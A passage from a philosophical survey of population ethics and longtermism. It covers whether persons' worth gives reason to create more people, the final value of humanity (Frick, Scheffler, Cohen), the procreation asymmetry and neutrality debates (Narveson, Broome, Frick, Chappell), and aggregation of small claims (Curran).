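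The two attitudes also differ in whether they leave anything to regret. Someone who pays $5 to receive $10 has nothing to regret, because both sums serve the single end of having more money. But if we harm one person to give another a larger benefit, the harm remains regrettable for the sake of the person who suffered it. Chappell thinks a utilitarian can feel this regret and still be right to cause the harm. So weighing one person's good against another's does not by itself show that someone treats either of them as a mere means.

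The philosopher Seth Lazar finds the contrast with Connie artificial. Total wellbeing is everyone's wellbeing taken together, so he doubts that anyone could value the total for its own sake but each person's share only as a means to it. Chappell (2018), in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, replies that a thing can be a means to a whole by being part of it, as each pleasant massage is part of someone's total pleasure. We can care about the whole and be indifferent to which parts make it up. This reply shows that Connie's attitude is coherent, and the comparison with money makes the attitude easy to recognise.

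Chappell's account fits future people less well. A utilitarian cannot have a separate desire for the wellbeing of a stranger she has never heard of, so he allows her a general concern for unknown people, which stands in for the particular concern she would have if she knew them. That will not work for merely possible people, because there is nobody in particular for the concern to be about. He suggests that we could still want Bill to have a happy child and Max to have a happy child as two separate ends, perhaps for the world's sake. He is less sure about the hundredth child born in the year 2500. If we can only think of distant future people as interchangeable, he says, every moral theory faces the same limitation. That may be true, but theories that rest most of their case on such people have more to lose from it. (Whether the worth of persons gives any reason to create them is a further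 matter.)

Chappell's reply is a good answer to the charge that utilitarians must see people as interchangeable. In terms of the rescuer's lists, his utilitarian cares about every entry separately and acts on the sum. She would therefore save and sacrifice the same people as Connie, although with different feelings. She would still favour replacing Maria with a happier Leo if the total would be higher even after counting Maria's interrupted plans. Chappell notes that utilitarians could give priority to existing people, but he does not think respect for the separateness of persons requires this.

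Chappell also sets aside the claim that separateness simply means a right not to be sacrificed for the greater good. He considers this version of the objection trivial because utilitarians obviously reject such a right. But the right was Nozick's main point. A person about to be sacrificed may be glad that the agent will feel regret, and still ask what entitles the agent to go ahead. Chappell leaves critics free to argue that utilitarians are wrong about which acts are right.

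### What gives persons their worth

Chappell gives separate value to each person's wellbeing, whereas Kantians give it to the person. Kantians therefore have to explain what about persons has this worth. Answering that persons are ends in themselves does not help. Theunissen points out in *The Value of Humanity* that calling someone an end in himself means that we must treat him in certain ways, so it cannot also explain why we must.

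Kant bases dignity on autonomy, the capacity to live by moral laws that one gives oneself. His readers disagree about how much this requires. Christine Korsgaard and Allen Wood think that dignity rests on the capacity to set ends, or choose goals for oneself. Bader objects that Kant thought choosing goals gives a human being only a higher price, and that dignity requires the capacity to act morally. Dean, in *Glasgow's Conception of Kantian Humanity*, doubts that Kant gave humanity a different kind of value from a good will, the settled commitment to do what is right.

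Korsgaard also offers an argument that does not depend on Kant's authority. When we pursue something, we treat it as worth pursuing because we have chosen it. Since our choosing gives the goal its value, we must also regard ourselves, the beings who choose, as valuable. Velleman has a related argument, which *Is Human Dignity the Ground of Human Rights* summarises as "Your interests matter because you matter." Spreading lies may help a racist movement, but that gives nobody a reason to do it, because the movement has no value. Similarly, Velleman thinks, what is good for you gives others a reason to act only if you have value.

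Theunissen (2023), in *Explaining the Value of Human Beings*, rejects this extension. Something useful only as a means does need a worthwhile end. But if a painting enriches the person looking at it, the enrichment explains why looking is valuable, without any assumption about the viewer's value. In her view, everything valuable, including human beings, is valuable because it is or can be good for someone or something. Human beings are valuable because they can be good for themselves.

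On this view, people's worth rests on their capacity to lead a good life, not on how well they are doing. People have final ends, such as a friendship, a craft or the study of philosophy, which they pursue for their own sake and which shape what they do. They live well by caring about such things in the right way, and living well is good for them.

If Maria is valuable because she is good for herself, it is not clear why anyone else should care. Theunissen replies that much of what is good for one person gives everyone reasons. For example, we have reason to want strangers to have food and shelter even if we don't share their point of view. She extends this to personal goals such as climbing Kilimanjaro, because anyone can see how skill, trust and self-reliance contribute to a good human life. On her view, we therefore have reason to protect other people's capacity to lead good lives and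 to help them use it.

Her account also has to cover people who value cruelty. She argues that enjoying someone else's oppression is not good for the person enjoying it, and that people who value badly still have the capacity to value well. She admits that this depends on an ambitious view of the human good, in which being just and caring about others are part of living well.

Her account explains why persons matter, but it does not imply that their worth cannot add up. She thinks human worth is the same basic kind of value that other valuable things have, so it could in principle come in larger and smaller amounts. She does not conclude that we should maximise it, because she has a different view of how we should respond to it. She thinks people should work out a coherent plan for helping others, perhaps through a vocation or by caring for a family. She also thinks someone may put a sister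 first without believing the sister matters more than a stranger. A totalist could accept her explanation of worth but reject her view of how to act.

### Equal worth, degrees and non-humans

If worth depends on a capacity, differences in that capacity could mean differences in worth. People vary greatly in how well they reason, plan and control themselves. If dignity belonged only to a good will, a cruel person might have none. Readings that base dignity on the capacity to set ends or to act morally protect equality better, because a cruel person normally has both capacities, though some people still have more of them than others.

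The usual solution is to make worth depend on having the capacity at all. Muders, in *Human Dignity*, argues that dignity belongs to everyone who is a member of a certain kind, and that membership has no degrees, just as no piece of gold is more truly gold than another. This would make everyone who qualifies equal. But defenders of this view have to explain why a small difference in capacity at the boundary matters so much when large differences above it do not matter. Without such a boundary, beings with much greater capacities than ours might have a higher status than persons.

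A boundary on who has dignity can also exclude some human beings. Muders thinks the concept of dignity leaves open whether it applies to newborns with anencephaly, who lack most of the brain, or to people in a persistent vegetative state. Someone who wants dignity to cover every human being could base it on membership of the species, but would then have to explain why species matters when rational capacity does not.

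Kant attributed dignity to rational nature, not to humanity as a biological species. According to the Bahá'í Chair's summary of Kerstein's account, a thinking being from another planet or a sufficiently complex computer could be a person, but a brain-dead human would not be. Bader's condition is stricter, because it would exclude a being that could choose goals and find clever ways to reach them but could not act out of respect for morality. It also excludes other animals, and on his reading the categorical imperative places no limits, for the animals' own sake, on how we treat them.

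Theunissen's approach gives animals a stronger position. They can flourish or fail to flourish, and she accepts that what is good for any living being is relevant to what we should do. She does not find it obvious that human wellbeing matters more than theirs, although the human capacity to choose final ends may affect what kinds of reasons we have. By contrast, in *Equal vs Identical Value*, Chappell (2009) valued each person's good separately but regarded individual chickens as mere means to total animal welfare.

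Regan went furthest in extending equal worth beyond humans. He thought that any animal with beliefs, desires, memories and some sense of its own future has the same inherent value as a human being. Yet he also argued that if a lifeboat carrying four humans and a dog had room for only four, the dog should go overboard, because death would be a smaller loss to the dog than to any of the humans. He would have given the same answer if there had been a million dogs, since no single dog would lose as much as a human would.

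## The view that humanity is valuable in its own right

Totalists find value in people's wellbeing, and Kantians in people themselves. Some philosophers think that humanity itself has value beyond that of its members and their wellbeing. Frick (2017) argues in *On the survival of humanity* that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake.

Two imagined futures show how this view differs from totalism. Each has ten billion people in every century for ten thousand centuries, and all 10¹⁴ lives are equally good. In the continuous future, each generation inherits the languages, sciences and institutions of the one before and adds to them. In the broken future, each generation starts from scratch and never learns that anyone lived earlier. Total wellbeing is the same in both futures and every life is at the same level, so totalists, averagists and prioritarians have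 no reason to prefer either. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, discusses a passage in which Frick describes disconnected generations of this kind. Frick thinks that the human species survives in such a case but that much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost.

### Sustaining humanity without multiplying it

Frick compares humanity with a species, a culture or a great work of art. We value such things for their own sake, and he thinks valuing them properly includes being disposed to preserve them. He thinks humanity deserves the same response because of its special capacities to reason, use complex language, respond to moral considerations, make art, do science and have a sense of history. If Frick is right, we have a moral reason to ensure that humanity survives, even if nobody benefits from coming into existence.

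Someone who wants tigers to survive need not want as many tigers as the world can hold. Frick argues more generally that we can cherish, protect and respect something without wanting more instances of it. Suppose the continuous future had a hundred billion people in each century instead of ten billion, all living equally well. A totalist would consider the larger population ten times as valuable, but Frick's argument gives no reason to prefer it. The argument therefore supports humanity's survival but not the largest possible population, and whether the future could hold 10¹⁴ or 10⁴⁵ lives makes little difference to the argument. Settling other planets might still be worthwhile as insurance against a disaster on Earth.

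Finneron-Burns finds an ambiguity in Frick's remark about instances. There is only one humanity, so "more instances" must mean more human beings. But if we should cherish human beings without creating more, we could cherish everyone alive and let humanity die out, an implication Frick has told her he does not intend. She suggests that humanity is more like a forest than a monument. Valuing a forest does not commit us to planting other forests, but trees die, so keeping the forest means planting new trees. Sustaining humanity likewise requires new people, though only enough to keep it going, and it is unclear how many that is.

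The argument is hard to combine with the calculations behind strong longtermism because it gives us a reason to keep humanity going but no figure for what an extra century of history is worth. It therefore cannot show by itself that preventing extinction outweighs the other good we could do. The comparison with art and nature also has limits, because human capacities, unlike paintings or canyons, make torture and genocide possible. Frick allows for this, since he wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state, not one in which it "grimly soldiers on", and accepts that bad enough lives would outweigh or cancel the reason to preserve it.

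### What we need later people for

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, starts from what people already care about. By "afterlife" he means the continued lives of other people after one's own death. He asks us to suppose that we will live a normal lifespan but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. Few of us would be indifferent to this merely because we would not be there to see it, so we must care about more than our own experiences. Scheffler also doubts that many people would decide how to feel about it by weighing the loss of all joy and love against the end of all cruelty and pain.

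Many activities would seem less worth doing if humanity were about to end. A cure for cancer, for example, may take generations to find, and most of the people it saved would live even later. Researchers accept that they may die before anyone finds it, but they would have much less reason to carry on if everyone else were about to die too.

The asteroid would also kill people we love, and that alone would fill us with dread. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which human beings have become infertile and the last generation is growing older, but nobody has to die early. He still expects widespread apathy and despair. He thinks that even reading a novel or eating a good meal might lose some of its value for people, because we may implicitly think of a human life as having a place in a continuing history. He calls this the afterlife conjecture,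 and he admits that nobody can verify guesses about how people would react. Scheffler doubts that people who grew up knowing they were the last generation would be any more confident, so disappointed expectations may not explain the despair.

Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, it matters more to us that strangers will live after us than that we ourselves survive. He points out that everyone now alive will be dead before very long and nobody treats this as a crisis, yet we would treat it as a catastrophe if no one came after us. Hiller calls this argument fallacious. The reasoning at least has a gap, because one thing can be a condition of others mattering without mattering more than they do. A teacher's preparation is pointless if no pupils turn up, but she need not care more about their attendance than about her own life. Scheffler anticipates part of this worry. He accepts that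 if a lack of some mineral made us lose interest in everything, the mineral would not matter to us more than our lives do. But he replies that the end of humanity, unlike the lack of a mineral, would matter to us in its own right and would strike us as a reason why other things mattered less. This shows that we care about humanity's future, but not that we care more about it than about ourselves.

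Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, gives four kinds of reasons for concern: love of humanity, our interest in activities whose value depends on humanity's survival, the wish to preserve what we value, and reciprocity between generations. Greaves explains in a review that Scheffler offers these as an alternative to a broadly utilitarian account based on moral duty and sympathy. These four reasons favour the continuous future in the test case, because nobody in the broken one would carry on our research or traditions. But they show only that humanity's survival matters to people with attachments like ours, which is a weaker claim than Frick's. According to Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, Scheffler also appeals to the value of humanity itself, though in the earlier lectures he doubted that human existence is so valuable that any future with people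 is better than every future without them.

The infertility case also bears only on the near future. Heyd (2023) argues in *The End of Humanity* that our lives need at most a few further generations to have meaning, and that extinction in a million years would not undermine that meaning. This seems right for most of Scheffler's examples. A cancer researcher, for instance, needs successors for only a century or two.

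### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a bias towards valuable things that already exist, and our civilisation is one of them. If we happily destroyed a fine statue to make a slightly better one, he thinks, we would be treating the old statue as a mere vessel for aesthetic value. We can value something as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to us, and a replacement would not inherit either kind of value. In the test case, this bias favours the continuous future even if people in the broken future would be slightly better off, though a large enough gain could outweigh the bias.

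Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, points out that we do not have reason to preserve every valuable thing. Nobody needs to preserve a chalk drawing on a pavement for ever, and anyone would exchange a pleasant sensation for a more pleasant one. People who apply Cohen's view to humanity therefore have to explain why humanity is more like a statue than a chalk drawing. Cohen's examples may also have other explanations. An old statue might have historical value that makes it better than its replacement after all. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) argues that Cohen's usual cases do not favour his view over standard theories of value, but it constructs another case that does favour it, at least for people who share his attitude.

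Nebel proposes that we have reason to preserve a thing if it is worth caring about for its own sake and preserving it is good for it. People clearly meet both conditions. Whether a civilisation does depends on what can have a good of its own. On the narrowest view Nebel considers, only people and other sentient beings can. On broader views, sunlight is good for a plant, and betrayal is bad for a friendship as well as for the friends. A civilisation could then have a good too, because it can prosper or decay. But having a good is not enough to give us reason to preserve it. Nebel observes that things can go well or badly for the Nazi Party, and this gives nobody a reason to want them to go well.

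Frick's argument does not depend on a civilisation having a good of its own. Kamm said that a painting can count in its own right even if nobody can act for its sake. If humanity is like a painting in this respect, it has final value but no moral status, and people who let it die out would not wrong it.

### Partnership and potential

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) offers further reasons to protect humanity that do not depend on adding up happiness. Following Edmund Burke, Ord describes human society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn, in which each generation inherits what earlier ones built and passes it on. Fanciullo reports a related argument by Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard that past people made great sacrifices for later generations, which will have been worthwhile only if later people exist and have lives worth living. On this argument, we owe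 it to past people to preserve humanity, and we would wrong them by letting it end. But many of them made their sacrifices for their children or their country, and a much shorter human future might be enough to make those sacrifices worthwhile.

Ord also appeals to humanity's potential, which he says extinction would destroy. Finneron-Burns notes that by "our" potential he cannot mean the potential of particular people. She, for example, expects to live about another forty-three years and does not expect to make scientific discoveries or sing at the Royal Opera House. The potential must belong to humanity as something that continues while its members come and go.

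Both appeals favour the continuous future. In the broken one, people receive nothing from earlier generations, and nobody can achieve anything that takes several generations of work. Totalists can value inheritance and progress as ways to improve lives, but neither improves anyone's life in the test case.

### What would count as humanity surviving

These arguments require an account of what must survive for humanity to survive. Finneron-Burns describes cases in which humanity seems to be over even though people survive. In one, a catastrophe leaves a man and a woman who can barely feed themselves and cannot rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. In a third, every human being lives a wretched life. The cases suggest that humanity consists at least partly in what people can do and how they live, so a dictionary definition of humanity as all living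 human beings would be incomplete.

If abilities, culture and flourishing are all that matter, other beings could replace us. Finneron-Burns imagines us copying our minds onto computers, or artificial intelligence becoming conscious and continuing our science and art. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Ord would include any new kinds of moral agent we create. Derek Shiller goes further and argues that we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for artificial beings with much better lives.

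Finneron-Burns rejects such replacement. For her, humanity requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. Drawing on Bernard Williams, she grants that which species has these capacities might not matter from the point of view of the cosmos, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. This argument does not apply to someone who lacks that feeling. Cohen's view gives a firmer reply to Shiller, because it counts the loss of an existing civilisation as a loss even if something better takes its place. Scheffler wrote that what matters to us is that the causal chain of generations continues. Crocker (2021) doubts this and argues that Scheffler's reasons would still apply if our causal connection to later beings were very unfamiliar. If conscious machines loved our music and finished our cancer research, they would meet many of the needs that Scheffler says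 we rely on later people to meet.

Her definition also has the odd implication that if everyone's life became wretched, humanity would already be extinct, even with billions of people still alive. It is clearer to say, as in one of the two readings of Frick that she considers, that humanity would still exist but would have lost its value.

### How much humanity could be worth

Fanciullo thinks that the wellbeing of future people is the only thing that makes humanity's survival valuable. He objects that defenders of the other views cannot plausibly say how much extra value humanity has. A gradual extinction in which nobody dies early seems better than a future in which everyone is miserable for ever, and he expects these defenders to agree. He thinks they should also prefer such an extinction if every future life were just barely not worth living, but prefer survival if every life were just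 barely worth living. If we change the lives from good to bad one at a time, there must be a point at which survival stops being better.

Suppose there will be 10,000 future lives, each worth +1 if good and −1 if bad. For a totalist, survival is better than extinction if more than 5,000 of them are good. If humanity's existence itself adds 1,000, survival is better if more than 4,500 are good, since the total at 4,500 is 4,500 − 5,500 + 1,000 = 0. Fanciullo sees no principled reason to choose one figure over another for the value of humanity's existence.

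Defenders could say instead that humanity loses its value as soon as total wellbeing is negative. Fanciullo argues that its value is then tiny, because it affects whether survival is better than extinction only when total wellbeing is exactly zero. Defenders could also say that some of these futures are imprecisely equal to extinction. Bach and Einstein, for example, may be imprecisely equal in genius, because neither seems greater and one more paper by Einstein would not have settled the matter. Fanciullo replies that some future would still have to be the first one worse than extinction, and choosing which one would be just as arbitrary.

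The charge of arbitrariness is weaker than it looks. Anyone who values both freedom and health has to weigh them without a formula, yet few people conclude that only one has value. A value can also be very large under some condition and absent otherwise. Every life in the test case is good, so someone could consistently think the continuous future far better than the broken one. Fanciullo's comparisons with extinction would not reveal this. But people who want humanity's value to guide expensive policies need to give some idea of its weight, and Frick's argument does not provide one.

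Heyd's more radical objection is that all value depends on valuers, by which he means human beings, so it makes no sense to ask how good or bad the world would be without them. If he is right, extinction cannot make the world worse. Frick could answer that people alive now are valuers and can care about what happens after they are gone. Heyd can accept this and still deny that their concern determines how good or bad a world without people would be. But his view also makes it hard to say that extinction would be better than endless misery, since that too compares a world with people to a world without them. He could say only that the misery would be bad for those who suffered it.

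### Whether the view sacrifices individuals

If humanity is something separate from its members, its good can conflict with theirs. Finneron-Burns gives the example of climate change that threatens humanity with extinction. Preventing it might require such large cuts in consumption that people suffer for the sake of the species, and she is not sure whether humanity's value could outweigh their suffering. Nozick would object that there is no social entity that could benefit from the sacrifice. Frick need not disagree, since something can have final value without being a beneficiary. A museum can value a painting for its own sake and spend a great deal on protecting it, but this does not imply that the museum may kill a guard to save the painting.

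The worry is strongest when the harms to individuals outweigh the benefits. In the numerical example, if humanity has a value of 1,000, a future with 4,600 good lives and 5,400 bad ones is better than extinction, but only because of humanity's own value. Totalists also accept futures in which many people have bad lives, but they can point to larger benefits for other people. Defenders of humanity's own value can avoid preferring such a future to extinction by counting that value only when total wellbeing is not negative.

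A free choice by everyone not to have children is a harder case. It might harm nobody, but it would end humanity, and preventing that would require some people to bear and raise children they did not want. Frick's argument gives people a reason to have children in this situation, but it does not settle whether that reason is strong enough to justify pressure or compulsion. Totalism gives them a similar reason, but one with no natural limit, because every additional happy person is a further gain, whereas Frick's reason applies only until there are enough people to keep humanity going.

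## Whether the worth of persons is a reason to create more of them

A couple with one daughter may think that nothing matters more than she does without seeing that as a reason to have a second child. Similarly, many people think that each person matters greatly and should have a good life, but not that the world needs more people. If the worth of persons is a reason to create them, a future with 10¹⁴ people contains that reason 10¹⁴ times over. If it is only a reason to treat people well once they exist, someone can respect every person fully and not mind whether billions more ever live. Bader's reading of Kant fits this second view. It treats dignity as a status, which is no more a reason to create persons than the equal status of voters is a reason to enlarge the electorate.

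### Making people happy and making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson gave this attitude its slogan in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." He had already argued for it in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), where he defended utilitarians against the charge that they must want as many happy children as possible. He thought every moral reason must concern somebody whom our acts make better or worse off. In his example, the king of Fervia announces that the Fervians will soon be much happier, because a city of very happy Martians is about to join the country. Average happiness will rise, but no existing Fervian will be any happier. Narveson thought a couple who claim to increase the general happiness by having a happy child make the same mistake, since the child did not exist before and so has not become happier.

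He did not think the same about miserable children. Suppose we have a duty not to inflict misery and a duty to make everyone as happy as possible. If Jones has no son, he breaks neither duty, since there is no son whom he fails to make happy. If he knowingly has a son who will be in pain all his life, he inflicts misery on that son and breaks the first duty. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the procreation asymmetry: we have a strong reason not to create a life that would be worse than nothing, but no reason to create a life just because it would be worth living.

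Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls Narveson's attitude to happy lives the intuition of neutrality and says he shares it. He finds it in ordinary policy, such as road safety. Many of the people saved by safer roads go on to have children, and the total wellbeing of their descendants will usually far exceed their own, but economists leave those descendants out when they value road safety. Overcrowding would not explain the omission, because the people saved also use resources, and nobody thinks we should therefore let them die.

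### Ann and Bob

Broome nevertheless argues that the intuition is false if it is about which outcomes are better. We can put his argument in terms of three possible worlds, which differ only in whether Bob exists and how well his life goes:

- Ann has a wellbeing of 10, and Bob never exists.
- Ann has 10, and Bob has 5.
- Ann has 10, and Bob has 8.

People with the intuition think that adding Bob is neutral whether his wellbeing is 5 or 8. If "neutral" means "equally good", both worlds with Bob are exactly as good as the world without him, and therefore as good as each other. But the world with Bob at 8 is better than the world with Bob at 5, since Bob gains 3 and Ann loses nothing. So at most one level of wellbeing can be neutral in this sense. Adding a life makes the world better if its wellbeing is above that level and worse if it is below.

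A defender can reply that a world with Bob and a world without him are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Broome's example is Sartre's student, who had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French. Slightly better army pay would make joining more attractive without making it better than caring for his mother. In the same way, the world with Bob at 5 and the world with Bob at 8 could both be incomparable with the world containing only Ann, even though the world with Bob at 8 is better than the one with Bob at 5.

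This reply solves the first problem but leads to another. Suppose that in a fourth world Ann has 8 and Bob has 9, and that a life at 9 is still within the neutral range.

1. The fourth world is better than the one where Ann has 10 and Bob has 5. It has more wellbeing, more evenly shared, and the worse-off person has 8 instead of 5.
2. The world where Ann has 10 and Bob has 5 is not worse than Ann alone at 10, because adding Bob at 5 is neutral.
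3. The fourth world is therefore not worse than Ann alone at 10. If it were, Ann alone would be better than the fourth world, and so also better than the world in step 2.

But compared with the world where she is alone, Ann has lost 2, and the only other change is the supposedly neutral addition of Bob. A bad change and a neutral one should together be bad. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because adding Bob stops the harm to Ann from making the outcome worse, and such an addition can also stop a benefit from making the outcome better.

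The problem grows with the number of people added. On the critical-range views that *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates* discusses, one world is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as well at every critical level within some range. Suppose the range runs from 1 to 9, and a disaster kills a million people, each of whom loses 4 units of wellbeing, but leads to ten million extra births at a wellbeing of 5. The deaths subtract 4 million units. The new people add 40 million at a critical level of 1 and subtract 40 million at a critical level of 9. The disaster therefore raises the total at one level and lowers it at the other, so it does not make the world worse. With only half a million extra births, the new people would add at most 2 million units, so the disaster would lower the total at every level and make the world worse.

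Broome, in *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, applies greedy neutrality to global warming, which in a pessimistic scenario will be killing about seven million people a year by 2100. Warming will also change the number of people who ever live, and he expects that change to be large because each generation passes it on to the next. Greedy neutrality would then imply that climate change is probably not bad. Broome finds this absurd and gives up the intuition of neutrality. He regrets doing so because we must then judge almost every policy by its effect on population, and we do not know how to value that effect. He also notes that many people who feel neutral about population think extinction would be terrible, although extinction is only an extreme fall in population.

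Broome's argument is about the goodness of outcomes, and he allows that the intuition may still hold as a claim about responsibility. A couple might make the world better by having a child and still do nothing wrong by not having one. Someone who begins with what we owe to persons can accept this without deciding which outcomes are best.

### Reasons that depend on someone existing

Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, defends the asymmetry as a claim about reasons of this kind. He lets everyone's wellbeing count but changes the kind of reason it provides. Some earlier defenders counted only the wellbeing of certain people, such as those who already exist, and so could not explain why a woman who will have one of two possible children should prefer to have the one whose life would go better.

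Totalists treat wellbeing as something to promote, whether by improving existing lives or by adding new ones. Frick points out that few other values work this way. We have strong reasons to treat one another justly, but it would be absurd to create people so that there could be more just relationships between them. His main comparison is with promises, which Narveson had also discussed, asking whether a duty to keep promises means that we must make as many as possible. Priya has a reason not to promise to walk her neighbour's dog tomorrow if she will be unable to do it, but being able to do it does not by itself give her a reason to promise. Any reason she has to keep a promise depends on her having made it to someone.

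Frick thinks that reasons to benefit people depend on their existence in a similar way. His argument has four steps:

1. It matters that people have wellbeing only because people themselves matter.
2. A person matters because he or she has moral status, which rests on facts about that person, such as a capacity to choose ends.
3. Someone who never exists has no such capacities, and so no moral status.
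4. If a possible happy person never exists, there is therefore nobody whose moral status makes the missing happiness a moral concern.

Frick still has to explain why we should not create miserable people. He proposes that we have a reason to ensure that, if we create a person, that person's life is at least worth living. We can comply either by giving the person a good enough life or by creating nobody. If a child would have an incurable disease that made life worse than nothing, we could comply only by not creating the child, so we have a reason not to. If the child would be happy, we would comply either way, so this reason favours neither choice. Frick compares this to needing an oxygen mask on Everest. A climber without a working mask has a reason to stay at home, but having a working mask is not a reason to climb.

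### Whether this makes good lives no better than nothing

Chappell replies to the version in Frick's *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). *Against Conditional Beneficence* points out that ensuring that anyone we create has a good life is logically the same as ensuring that we don't create anyone whose life is bad, so Frick's reasons are purely negative. A broken promise is worse than no promise, but a kept promise is no better than none. If people are like promises, a bad life is worse than no life, but a wonderful life is no better. Chappell calls this "appallingly nihilistic" and thinks it gives us no reason to prefer a future utopia to a barren rock, even if choosing the rock would make people alive today only slightly happier.

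People matter a great deal in Frick's theory, since how they fare and how others treat them is of moral concern. The charge that they have no value on this view is therefore overstated. Frick can also prefer the utopia because of humanity's final value. But that preference would not be based on the worth of the individuals who would live there, and Chappell finds that basis missing.

Chappell's objection to the argument about moral status is more damaging. A happy person who never exists does not miss out on happiness, but a miserable person who never exists is not spared misery either, and Frick wants to say that we had a reason to prevent that misery. Frick replies that we can have a reason against a world because of someone who would suffer in it, even if that person never exists. Chappell asks why we cannot equally have a reason in favour of a world because of someone who would flourish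 in it.

Nothing in Frick's four steps rules this out. To get the asymmetry, he must also assume that only bad lives, or lives worse than they could have been, give reasons of this kind. He grants that his notion of a moral standard is one-sided, and he relies on the argument about moral status to justify using it. Aaron (2022) also rejects the comparison with promises, and denies that acting for people's sake implies having no reason to create them. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, also criticise the account, but find it more plausible than its predecessors.

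Respect for persons does not establish the asymmetry. Frick and Chappell both claim to care about wellbeing for the sake of the person who has it, but they disagree about whether that concern extends to creating that person. The asymmetry may still be true, and someone who finds it more certain than any theory can take it as a starting point.

### Weaker reasons to add good lives

Chappell proposes a hybrid view rather than accepting totalism, on which we have strong reasons to care about people who exist independently of our choice, for their own sake, and weaker impersonal reasons to bring further good lives into existence. Deciding to have another child is no substitute for rescuing a drowning one, although either might add one good life to the total. Frick calls this sort of hybrid view a weak asymmetry.

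The hybrid view does not imply that anyone has a duty to have children. Chappell compares pregnancy with organ donation. The lives of people with kidney failure are valuable, but this does not entitle them to a stranger's kidney, and forcing someone through a pregnancy would be a more serious violation than taking a kidney. We can therefore reject a duty to have children without denying that children's lives are good.

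A great deal depends on how much weaker the impersonal reasons are. Suppose that adding a good life counts for a thousandth as much as saving an existing person. The asteroid deflection system considered earlier costs $400 per life if the future holds 10¹⁴ lives. The discount raises that to $400,000 for the equivalent of saving one existing person, a hundred times what it costs to save someone with malaria nets. If the future could hold 10¹⁸ lives, however, the cost falls to $40, and the asteroid system is again cheaper than the nets.

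When more than a tiny change in risk is at stake, even the lower estimate is enough. Suppose a disease is about to make everyone infertile, and the only way to stop it will kill a billion people. If stopping it would allow 10¹⁴ future people to exist, their lives count as 10¹⁴ ÷ 1,000 = 10¹¹ existing lives. That is a hundred times the number of people killed, so the weaker reasons still outweigh the deaths, and would do so even if the measure had only a 2% chance of working.

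Any fixed discount, however steep, fails if the future is large enough. Dividing by a million instead of a thousand would protect the billion people at 10¹⁴ future lives but not at 10¹⁸. Someone could instead cap the total value of additional lives at, say, that of a hundred million existing people. But near the cap, another billion good lives would add almost nothing, and it is hard to see why those people's lives should be worth less because others had lived well.

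Another option is to let impersonal reasons count only when no existing person's life is at stake. This would protect the billion, but almost any large sum of money could save somebody, so the hybrid would come close to neutrality in practice. Rights like the one against forced pregnancy limit what we may do to people for the sake of larger numbers, but not how much the larger numbers count, and they would not stop a government from moving its whole health budget to asteroid defence. Chappell is not trying to prevent this sort of result in general. He thinks weaker reasons can add up to very significant ones, and that this is why avoiding extinction should be a high priority even for people who reject totalism.

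### Longtermist aims if new lives are neutral

For someone who is neutral about creating new lives, preventing extinction is mainly a way to protect people who are alive at the time. With eight billion people on Earth, reducing the risk of extinction by one in two million saves 4,000 of them in expectation, so the $20 billion asteroid system would cost $5 million per life saved. The 10¹⁴ future lives would not strengthen the case for building it, though humanity's final value might.

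The worth of persons supports aims such as sparing future people a lasting tyranny much better than it supports creating more people, because those aims concern people who will exist anyway. But "people who will exist anyway" cannot refer to particular individuals, since large policies also change who is born, as in Parfit's choice between energy policies. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer gives the example of a carbon policy that is slightly worse for everyone now alive and much better for the trillions of people who will live two centuries or more from now, none of whom would have existed without it.

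Supporters of neutrality therefore need a reason to prefer that better-off people exist rather than different, worse-off people. Frick adds the rule that, when choosing between two possible people, we have more reason to create the one for whom we can better meet the standard that a life should go well. Chappell doubts that this rule fits the rest of Frick's theory. If each person's standard is the best life open to that person, someone with a severe congenital condition might meet theirs fully, while a much happier person fell slightly short of theirs. A single scale for everyone would avoid this, but Chappell thinks it fits poorly with the idea that we have reasons only to avoid failing people. Without some such rule, the neutral view would give us reason to prevent future lives that are worse than nothing, but hardly any reason to make good future lives better.

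The asymmetry can even count against survival. Suppose that one in a thousand of the 10¹⁴ future lives would be worse than nothing. We would have reason to prevent those 10¹¹ bad lives but no reason to create the good ones, so extinction would seem preferable unless something else counted against it. Frick denies that the asymmetry commits us to opposing procreation, and he can appeal again to humanity's final value. The hybrid view may face a similar difficulty. Suppose it divides the value of good additional lives by a thousand but counts bad ones in full. If the bad lives are as bad as the good ones are good, the two almost exactly cancel. Supporters of either view therefore have a strong reason to make bad lives rarer in any future humanity has.

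## Small chances for very many people against large claims of a few

People who see no value in adding lives can still care about those who will live anyway. But most attempts to help the far future give each future person only a tiny chance of a benefit, so longtermists rely on the number of future people being huge. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that this reasoning fails if small claims cannot always add up to outweigh a large one. Curran (2022) first made the case in a working paper, *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*. She grants that future people have the same claims on us as people alive today and sets aside the problem that our policies change who is born. If she is right, we may owe the far future much less effort than longtermists think, even if every future person matters as much as we do.

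### Which claims can add up

Curran begins with a driverless train heading for a man who lies unconscious on the track. A bystander can pull a lever to stop the train. This would save the man but make every passenger somewhat late. We can suppose the delay has no further effects, such as a missed operation. Most people think the bystander must pull the lever, however many passengers there are.

On a fully aggregative view, she should let the man die if the train carries enough passengers. If his death is as bad as ten million delays, for example, she should not stop a train carrying eleven million people. Some philosophers reply that no number of delays is worse than a death. Curran finds that implausible and relies instead on the reply that letting the train run on might have the better outcome overall but would still be wrong.

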